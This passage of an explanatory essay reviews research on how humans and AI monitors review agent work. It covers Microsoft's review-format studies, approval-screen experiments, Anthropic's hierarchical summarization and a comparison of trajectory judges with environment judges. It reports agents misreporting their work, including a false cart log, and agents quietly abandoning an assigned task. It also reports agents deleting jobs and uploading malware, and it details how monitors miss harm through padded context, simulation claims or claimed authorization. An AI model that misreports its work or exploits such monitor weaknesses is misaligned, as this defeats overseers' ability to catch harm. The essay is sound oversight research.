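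These earlier decisions explain the refusal on January 22 better than the slides do. But the summary had at least one recorded effect in the week before re-entry. On January 29, a senior NASA official accepted an offer of military photographs, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had concluded that the flight was safe. Nobody took the photographs. If the managers had heard on January 24 that the analysis relied on pieces hundreds of times too small, that official might have treated the offer as urgent.

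### What a single accident can show

The surviving records are enough to show, without a comparison group, that the size comparison was in the 7:00 briefing but missing from the 8:00 summary. We can't tell from them whether managers would have acted differently if they had heard the figure.

The engineers had the full analysis and wanted photographs, while the senior managers heard a three-minute summary and did not. The difference in detail may not explain this, because the engineers had wanted photographs since before they made the slides, and they weren't responsible for the launch schedule. McCormack is also a partial counterexample to that explanation, since he heard the full briefing and still told the managers that nobody had found a danger.

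Hindsight also makes the slide look worse. Tufte chose it knowing how the flight had ended, and the board received many similar slides from NASA during its investigation. Some slides in this style must have accompanied flights that landed safely, and we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from a single accident.

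## Microsoft's studies of people checking an agent's work

Researchers can test how format affects review by showing people finished agent runs in different formats and counting the mistakes they catch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, worked toward such a comparison in three studies published in February 2026. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. Participants judged whether an agent had answered a question or carried out an errand correctly, so the studies didn't test whether people notice when an agent has harmed someone.

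The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its interface shows a plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. At the end it adds a "Final Answer" with a summary of the process. A user can read only the answer or review the whole trace.

### Ten wrong totals out of twelve

In the first study, participants gave the agent three errands at once, because the researchers wanted to see how people check its work while their attention is divided. The participants could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser.

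The worst results came from an errand to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment.

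People did much better at ordering a pizza, where one of nine completed attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log was false, not merely neutral, and the participant could have disproved it by looking at the browser.

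Many participants checked mainly the final answer, and some opened the trace only if the answer looked unlikely. A total based on an estimated youth price looks believable, so it gives such a reader no reason to open the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) that coding agents' closing reports mention only about one action in eleven.

Other participants noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that a list of tuna recipes was one short and thought it was probably good enough. It is often sensible to overlook a missing recipe, but a reviewer who overlooks a missing line in a report on 14 disconnections has made a much worse decision.

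### Three ways to summarise a finished run

The second study tested three shorter formats. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first. Participants imagined returning to a task the agent had finished, then said whether its answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. The full trace was always available beside the summary, and clicking parts of the summary opened screenshots with the relevant passage highlighted.

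The researchers used the aquarium question to illustrate the formats but tested the formats on other questions. The wording in the last column of this table is invented.

| Format | Contents | How it might treat the aquarium question |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in boxes, joined by arrows | Find pass prices → find ticket prices → multiply by four visits → subtract |
| Citation | A short text with the answer, the reasons and an outline of the process, with links to screenshots | "Passes would save the family money because four visits cost more", with a link for each price |
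| Specification | A checklist of requirements, then a list of assumptions | Requirement met: covers two adults and two children. Assumption: the family lives outside Washington |

Participants caught the most wrong answers with the Specification and the fewest with the Flowchart.

| Format | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers | Right answers accepted | Average time on right answers |
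|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7 min 7 s | 92% | 5 min 20 s |
| Citation | 52% | 4 min 54 s | 83% | 9 min 34 s |
| Specification | 65% | 9 min 2 s | 100% | 8 min 12 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best format from the worst. Each format also had its own questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, and some errors may have been easier to spot than others. In the Specification format, one wrong answer was that no gym near a park in Manhattan offered early classes, which many people would doubt immediately. In the Flowchart format, one wrong answer was a link to the wrong database of dog genomes, which looks fine to a non-geneticist. Scoring also differed between formats, since "Insufficient information" counted as a good response to both wrong answers in the Citation format,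 but to only one of the two in each of the others.

The Specification may also have worked partly because it was awkward to use. Participants returned to the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times for the Flowchart and twice for the Citation. One participant found it so confusing that they mostly checked the whole trajectory instead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that losing track of the process might have made people think harder. If so, the benefit depends on readers having enough time. A supervisor who spent nine minutes on each of forty summaries would need six hours.

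### A sensible plan, badly carried out

Researchers use *overreliance* to mean accepting a system's output when it is wrong. When participants did this, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have done the same.

Reviewers can judge an agent's plan from a list of its steps, but the list is poor evidence of how well the agent carried out the plan. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant caught an error because the agent had left out the step of reading the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child. If the agent had included that step but misread the reviews, the list would have looked complete. Another participant said that the Flowchart could reveal an error only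 if one of its steps was based on a wrong assumption.

Supporting evidence could reassure people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because there was evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had not opened all the screenshots.

Assumptions helped because they drew attention to choices that a list of actions leaves out. Ignoring a resident price isn't a separate action, so a faithful record of an agent that chose the non-resident price may never mention the alternative. Two participants used the assumptions to find errors, and another liked them because they felt that citations alone led a reader to follow the agent's path. The Specification also marked requirements that the agent hadn't met. One participant said the other two formats conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

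The power cut example shows how these findings might apply to harmful actions. A flowchart would show an orderly process that achieves the goal: find overdue accounts, disconnect them, confirm that none remain. A checklist would have a tick beside "no account is more than 60 days overdue". The danger would appear only in a list of assumptions, as an entry such as "homes with medical equipment may be disconnected", and only if the list's writer recognised that as an assumption. The researchers wrote the lists by hand in these studies, so they didn't test whether an automatic summariser would recognise such assumptions.

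### Faster, with more confidence in the mistakes

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the Specification and compared it with a copy of the original interface. The new version kept the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passages and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement.

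Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four in each interface. Half the answers in each set of four were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and swapped the sets between interfaces, so both interfaces covered the same questions, unlike in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per question, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

Because seconds, percentages and confidence ratings are on different scales, the researchers reported each difference as *Hedges' g*, which measures it in standard deviations and shrinks it slightly to correct for small samples. For two separate groups of judgements, the formula is approximately

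g = [1 − 3/(4df − 1)] × (M₂ − M₁)/s

where M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and df is the number of judgements minus two. When participants missed an error, for example, their average confidence was 3.64 with the original interface and 4.82 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 1.34, so the raw difference is 0.88 standard deviations. With 22 judgements the correction is 0.96, which gives 0.85. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

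| Measure | Original | New | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

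Participants found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, although the interval for that effect includes zero. Accuracy rose by only two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from accepting two more right answers with the new one.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people who accepted an answer were about 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a team could have used low confidence to choose which approvals to check again. With the new interface, they were equally confident in right and wrong answers. This result is based on only 11 missed errors per interface, and its interval only just excludes zero, so it needs repeating with more people.

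The green ticks may be part of the explanation, because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, while the error was elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

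### Similar results with other agents

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports much the same pattern with a different design. Its tool picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with the tool and four with the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both versions included a step-by-step trajectory. Participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the tool and 168 without it, and their confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the tool and 4.82 without it.

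When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases (67.9%) with the tool and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants again checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted its answer without looking at how it had carried out those steps.

Confidence was an equally poor guide for the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of those they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught.

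Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, but if vigilance fades that quickly, a safety reviewer who reads hundreds of harmless runs between harmful ones is likely to miss harm.

### When the wrong decision does harm

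*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that tests whether a display's format affects how often people let an agent do harm. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request is accurate, and the auditor is an approved recipient. But the request omits where the file's contents came from, which is the one fact that makes sending it a breach.

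The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones, making 960 decisions in total. The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published rates.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
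| Description with the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, organised around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with fuller displays were more suspicious and better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Greater suspicion alone can't explain the improvement. If readers of the short description had been suspicious enough to refuse as many harmless requests as the last group did, but no better at telling the two kinds apart, they would still have approved about 43% of the harmful ones.

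This study comes closer than any other to showing that a short, bland description makes reviewers miss harm, but its groups differed in more than how much of the agent's work they saw. The two shorter screens also left out the user's original instructions, so reviewers may not have remembered that an action broke a restriction. The study also doesn't test neutral wording, because the short description contained fewer facts than the log.

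The last two versions contained the same facts. In the invoice scenario, the stated consequence was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't call this a violation, so the wording was as neutral as the log's. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the stated consequence and 39 of 120 with the log, and their median decision took 33 seconds rather than 39. After adjustment, approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the stated consequence, but the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the difference may not be real. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

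In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better when they saw the stated consequence than when they saw the log. In Microsoft's third study, confidence rose most when people were wrong. One difference is that Hossain and colleagues showed only correct statements, while the Microsoft checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues say the necessary next step is to test deliberately wrong summaries.

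The harm in their scenarios was a breach of the user's instructions, such as sending data to someone who shouldn't have it. Nobody rated how serious each breach was, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers who understood a breach underestimated it. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, with 20 in each group. Half the requests they saw were harmful, a far higher share than real reviewers see.

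Two other experiments suggest that people often fail to recognise when they need to object. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agents, but they did less to help people stop such an action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a judgement was needed.

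The other, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly turned against them. Only 8.6% noticed. Some technical experts were more easily deceived than other participants because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Li and colleagues didn't compare summary formats, but they didn't tell participants to look for anything wrong. By contrast, participants in the Microsoft studies of finished runs saw the question "Is this result correct?" every time, and those in Hossain and colleagues' experiment had to approve or refuse each request.

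Salerno and colleagues interviewed software practitioners, several of whom said they skip the reasoning an agent displays, or stop reading it partway, because there is too much of it.

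## Anthropic's two-stage summaries for misuse review

The programmers who skip an agent's reasoning each supervise one agent, but safety staff at an AI company have to look for misuse by all of its customers. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its AI model Claude that could operate a computer. The company had Claude summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, to find out whether customers were using it for spam, fraud or something nobody had anticipated. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes this method.

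Anthropic designed the method to catch people who misuse an agent, but in the power cut the utility had a legitimate goal and the agent caused the harm. Anthropic has since used the method to look for harm by its own agents, with mixed results.

### From one interaction to a report on a user

In the first stage, Claude summarizes a single interaction, which consists of everything the model received and its reply. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and has a fixed structure, which covers what the user was trying to do, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

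Several hundred of these summaries fit into the amount of text a model can read at once. In the second stage, Claude reads a batch of them, usually all from one user, and writes a report. The report breaks down the user's activity by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions so that a reader can open the originals. Claude also assigns a tier of harm, using the definitions and examples in its instructions. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which reports its staff should review, and staff can then warn or ban the user.

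Claude has instructions to look for harm, so it will usually describe an interaction as harmful if it recognises the harm. These summaries are therefore not neutral in the way that "14 account status changes processed" is. Harmful interactions get bland descriptions when Claude misses the harm. Those interactions also tend to get a low tier, so a person is unlikely to read about them.

### Harms that no single record shows

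A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. The record of one click could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads all of it can only guess, and d′ is zero however concrete the record is. A summary of several hundred interactions can reveal the pattern, so here it is better evidence than any one of the raw records.

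AI companies had mostly relied on *classifiers*, models that score one interaction at a time against a list of harms. A classifier would give each click in a click farm a low score, and adding up hundreds of low scores still wouldn't reveal the farm.

Anthropic had already found abuse of this kind with another tool, Clio, which looks for patterns across users by grouping their conversations by topic and writing a title and summary for each group. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Hierarchical summarization instead examines one user in more depth.

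Sumers and colleagues also told the summariser to flag anything overtly harmful, and it flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, which weren't on its list of harms. This is an advantage over a classifier trained on a fixed list. But almost anyone would find such purchases alarming, so the example doesn't show that the summariser would notice an unlisted harm that looked routine.

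Models that read long raw records directly can also miss harm. Anthropic tested this for its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using internally in April 2026. Two versions of a monitoring model caught 90% and 87% of a set of difficult test cases. When staff put 200,000 tokens of harmless material before each case and another 200,000 after it, the rates fell to 5% and 32%. In practice, Anthropic runs the monitor many times along a transcript, which should reduce the problem. Still, researchers comparing summaries with full records shouldn't assume that whoever reads the full record will find the harm.

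### What 96% and 98% measured

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team checked the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions, some from real customers and some from *red-teaming*, in which staff pose as attackers. They rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (including everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They judged 96% of summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether an interaction was harmful.

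These are good results on a serious worry, since a summariser that made things up would be useless. But the checkers could compare each summary with the original, while a safety reviewer often has only the summary. The relabeled account of the power cut was "Completed service adjustments at 14 homes with overdue bills, one flagged for home oxygen equipment". A checker who had just read the log would know that "service adjustments" meant cutting off the power. The sentence contains nothing invented and mentions the oxygen equipment, so it could score well on both questions. Walker and colleagues' participants likewise judged both soft and harsh wordings largely truthful, but reacted to them differently.

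The 96% and 98% figures could both be correct even if people who read only the summaries flagged far fewer harmful cases than people who read the originals. Only a direct comparison of the two groups would show whether this happened.

In the check on Clio, Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 conversations with their summaries and also found 96% of the summaries accurate. Accuracy was 93% for randomly chosen conversations and 98% for those that Anthropic's automated tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The most common error was omission. In long conversations about several subjects, Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests but typically kept the more harmful ones. This pattern suits a safety team, provided Claude can tell which requests are harmful.

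Overly general wording was more of a problem when Clio described groups of conversations. Checkers found 99% of the titles accurate for ordinary groups and 96% for groups of flagged conversations. Inaccurate titles for flagged groups usually named the type of harm too generically. In a separate test on invented conversations, Clio categorized ordinary subjects with 94% accuracy and harmful subjects with 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about harmful material explains some of this gap. They also suspect that the harmful test conversations were of lower quality, and some of their categories overlapped.

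Privacy rules also encourage abstraction. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from Clio, explains that a model grades each group's description from 1 to 5 and gives the best grade to descriptions with only general details. A description that mentioned 12 Alder Court would get a poor grade. Anthropic turns this audit off when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. Hierarchical summaries can also include names and places, because Anthropic restricts access to them in the same way as access to the originals.

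### Reviewers who stop at a harmless-looking report

Anthropic found the second stage harder to check because a report on a user contains broad conclusions based on hundreds of interactions. Staff therefore checked the reports while using them. A reviewer first read the report and, if she agreed that it indicated a possible violation, opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions.

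This is a sensible way to avoid punishing innocent users. If Claude had exaggerated, or had cited the few interactions that supported its view, the reviewer would probably have noticed from the random sample. But reviewers didn't have to open anything if the report looked harmless. If Claude had softened or omitted a harm, the reviewer would have had no reason to look further and would have agreed with Claude.

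The team then compared Claude's harm tiers with the reviewers' verdicts, using precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged users who really broke the rules, and *recall* is another name for the hit rate. The precision figure is trustworthy, because reviewers had checked the originals for the users they confirmed. Recall could be too high, because if a harm was missing from the report, clearing the user would have counted as correct. Anthropic also used these comparisons to improve the summariser's instructions. This would bring the tiers closer to what reviewers concluded from the reports, but it couldn't correct for harms missing from those reports.

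Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable as indicators of how people were using Claude. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little else to find, but a system that missed less obvious harms would have produced the same result.

### How losses add up over two or three stages

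Suppose that each stage of summarising keeps the decisive detail of a harmful case 95% of the time. The 95% is invented, but it is close to the scores above. The chance that the detail survives is

one stage: 0.95 = 95%

two stages: 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

three stages: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

The third stage might be a weekly digest that the head of a safety team reads instead of the reports. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, about 98 would be missing the decisive detail from their summaries after two stages and 143 after three, even though each summariser did well when tested separately. Human organisations lose facts in the same way, as NASA did before the space shuttle Columbia was destroyed.

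The second stage may well keep the detail less than 95% of the time, because it condenses hundreds of summaries into one report, which leaves little room for any single important line. If it kept the detail 80% of the time, the detail would get through both stages in only 76% of cases.

The summaries are much less likely to miss repeated harms. If signs of a click farm appear in 20 interactions and a poor first stage keeps each sign only half the time, the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million, assuming the errors are independent. But if Claude thinks the user is testing a website and describes every click as "interface testing", the errors are not independent, and the summaries lose all 20 signs.

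A two-stage summary of the utility's activity would probably mention disconnections, because there were 14 of them, but it could easily omit the oxygen flag at 12 Alder Court, which appears once and shows that one of them was dangerous. Two-stage summaries are therefore better suited to the harms Anthropic built them for than to a single grave event among routine work. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Clio, which they say is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

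### Estimating the misses from a random sample

A safety team can estimate how many harms its summaries hide by reading some originals whose summaries looked fine. Suppose a team receives reports on 10,000 users in one month. Reviewers think 200 of the reports look bad and check the originals for all of them. They then read the originals for 500 users chosen at random from the other 9,800.

| How the report looked | Users | Originals checked | Harmful use found |
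|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Fine | 9,800 | 500 | 2 |

Two harmful users in 500 is 0.4%, and at that rate there would be about 39 among all 9,800. The team's estimated hit rate is then 150 ÷ (150 + 39), or 79%. Without the sample, the team would have known only about the 150 harmful users its reviewers caught, and might have concluded that it missed nobody.

The estimate is rough because it depends on two cases. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 141 missed users, so the true hit rate could be anywhere from 52% to 97%. Even if the sample had contained no harmful users, there could be nearly 60 among the 9,800. The people who read the sample should not see the summaries first, because a reassuring summary might influence how they interpret the original.

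Reading the originals for 500 users would take a lot of work. The team could reduce the work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as cases that an early stage flagged and a later stage dropped, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It would still need some cases that no stage had flagged, because otherwise it would learn nothing about harms that every model missed.

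### From customers to Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) adds harmful hacking to the activities monitored with hierarchical summarization, alongside computer use. It also notes that automated influence operations may look like violations only in aggregate. Anthropic still uses classifiers to detect violations as they happen, Clio to study broad patterns, and investigators to study the most severe misuse.

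By April 2026, Anthropic was also using the method to monitor agents run by its own staff. According to the *Alignment Risk Update*, monitoring models first flag suspicious exchanges. A second stage filters out common false alarms and uses hierarchical summarization to select the most worrying cases. For one of the two monitors, this stage discards 95% of the flags and sends about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Across the whole system, researchers read roughly 50 trajectories a week.

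Staff tested that second stage by hiding five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and it surfaced four of them. With only five cases, the 95% interval for the true detection rate is about 28% to 99%. Anthropic had not run the same test on the other monitor's second stage, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many more harmful cases they would miss.

In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs running on the company's computers. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached researchers through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasised the most dangerous kinds of risk, and says it would have liked to see these cases too. They resemble the power cut more than click farms do, because an agent caused damage during a legitimate task. However, the first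 stage had already detected the problem, so the failure was in how the pipeline prioritised it. The pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions the model took, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

In a test of a separate system that monitors training, the monitor labeled a harmful act, an attempted *reward hack*, as "wasted / inefficient tool usage". In a reward hack, a model tries to score well without doing the task as intended, in this case by using a tool in an unsupported way. A person skimming a list of such labels would be unlikely to open that one.

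Anthropic has used random samples to check some of its other model judges. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated tests of behaviour. They picked a substantial minority of these at random, by text search, or by other means that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important problems that the judges had missed. This is encouraging for those judges, but the checks didn't measure what the summarising stage discards.

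Sampling actions to save money can leave out more than summarising them does. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists a monitor that reads both sides of an exchange but covers only 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents. Another monitor reads all output in which those agents reason at length, so it may still flag a harmful action outside the 25%. If it doesn't, human reviewers won't receive a summary of that action.

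### Millions of records, read first by models

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, describes a case in which people relied on summaries and missed something written plainly in the record. Researchers had set several Claude agents to search for training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. They followed the work mainly through scores, the data and summaries. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques, and wrote this in the agents' shared notebook. Others followed its example. The scores stayed normal, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. Nobody came to harm, and no comparison group of researchers read the notebook from the start, so we can't tell from this case how much the summaries contributed.

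Later reviews have been far larger. For almost a year, a misconfigured setting turned off the biological-weapons classifier on a system that contractors used to give feedback on Claude. The system held 133 million conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says that staff examined the 62 that didn't come from red-teaming and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. Reading those 62 couldn't show whether Claude Sonnet 5 had missed such misuse in the conversations it didn't flag.

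OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also has models review conversations before people do. Its AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, diagnose what the model did wrong, and group the findings into themes. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules in these conversations. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults, which is a reason to let models read first. But a search based on the user's mood would miss a harm that leaves the user content, such as a power cut that clears the overdue list.

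As of late 2026, models do nearly all the reading at this scale, and people see what the models select. Neither company appears to have published a comparison between reviewers who read only summaries and those who read the originals.

The process that selects transcripts for review can also miss harmful ones before anyone writes a summary. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

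Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors, which read an agent's reasoning after the event, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one Anthropic found most concerning, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The monitor treated as true the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

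## Records the agent wrote about itself

The monitored agent wrote the statements that misled Anthropic's monitor. Every trajectory contains text written by the agent. In the log of the power cut, the flag for home oxygen equipment came from the utility's database, but the agent wrote the line about disconnection removing an account from the overdue list. The agent often writes the entire final report, which may be all that a supervisor reads. Like an audit senior's file, the report can repeat its writer's oversights even if the writer was honest.

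The agent also influences the parts of the trajectory it didn't write, because it decides which commands to run. If it had disconnected all 14 homes with a single command and never opened the individual accounts, the oxygen flag would not appear in the trajectory. A supervisor who read every line would learn that 14 homes had lost power, but she would have to look in the utility's database to find out that one of the cuts could kill somebody.

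### Reading the record or inspecting the result

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared these two ways of looking for harm. One judge model read the trajectory, including the agent's instructions and its final message. A second judge used the same model and definition of harm but saw none of the agent's account. It had tools to inspect whatever the agent had acted on, such as files and saved browser data.

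The researchers used three settings. In the first, agents worked on a computer's files through a command line, and in the second they used a web browser. Many of the tasks in these two settings were harmful, such as stealing private files or tampering with saved payment cards, and an independent check of the files or browser data showed whether the harm had happened. The third setting consisted of recorded runs of agents operating a computer, which people had labelled safe or unsafe. The second judge had no live computer to examine in this setting, so it inspected recordings of the screen and the original files.

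Both judges reached a verdict on 127 real harms.

| Setting | Real harms | Caught by both | Environment judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Recorded computer use | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The environment judge caught 78% of the harms and the trajectory judge 60%. Flagging a run whenever either judge did would have caught 86%.

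The trajectory judge did worst in the browser, where it caught 5 of 22 harms. Unlike a click, a typed command usually makes its effect clear. In one run, an agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy, and the trajectory recorded only that the agent had written a card. A reader would have needed to know which card was there before to recognise the substitution, and the raw record omitted that detail even before anyone summarised it.

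Inspecting the result also misses some harms. Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught were in the recorded runs, where the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but left the computer unchanged, so the attempt was visible only in the trajectory. One of the other two may be a labelling mistake, because somebody had apparently tampered with the file before the agent started. Deletions are also difficult to detect, because a judge that inspects the computer afterwards can't distinguish a deleted file from one that never existed.

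The environment judge also raised more false alarms. Of the 86 harmless runs, all from the third setting, it flagged 14 and the trajectory judge flagged 6. Flagging every run that either judge flagged would have produced 15 false alarms. The earlier formulas can convert these figures into sensitivity and criterion for that setting.

| Recorded computer use | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
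|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory judge | 67% | 7% | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| Environment judge | 64% | 16% | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| Flag if either does | 77% | 17% | 1.68 | 0.10 |

In this setting, the trajectory judge told harmful runs from harmless ones better than the environment judge did. Combining the two caught six more harms than the trajectory judge alone but added nine false alarms. The comparison may be a little unfair to the environment judge, because people had labelled these runs by reading the trajectories. If they missed a harm that was visible only on the screen, a judge that correctly flagged it would have been marked as raising a false alarm.

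Neither judge raised a false alarm in the other two settings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the command-line setting had only one run without real harm, and the environment judge gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs.

Setia and colleagues also gave a third judge both the trajectory and the tools. On the recorded runs, it made 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the judge with only the tools. In one browser case, it missed a harm that the judge with only the tools found. The researchers conclude that a judge with an account of what happened stops checking for itself. Another explanation is that it needed fewer calls because the trajectory already contained some of the information, since it caught 102 of 126 harms, about the same proportion as the judge with only the tools. But it caught fewer than the other two judges caught between them.

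Even with easy access to the customer database, a supervisor might also check it less if she has the agent's report. If so, she should look at what happened to the customers before reading the report.

### More narration, or a claim of permission

An agent's account of its actions could mislead a judge through its length or its claims. Setia and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with two tasks in which an agent copied private files into a folder whose name suggested theft. They ran each task three times under each of five sets of instructions. The harmful command and its effect on the files were identical every time.

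One comparison varied whether the instructions asked the agent for a single line or a formal confirmation of its work. The trajectory judge caught 3 of 6 harmful runs with the single line and 4 of 6 with the formal confirmation, so extra narration didn't lower detection. In the other comparison, the agent wrote a formal confirmation both times, and detection fell from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6 when the instructions also presented the task as authorized. The environment judge, which saw neither the instructions nor the agent's account, caught all 30 harmful runs.

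The sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. If the framing had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The whole drop came from one of the two tasks, where detection went from 3 of 3 to none.

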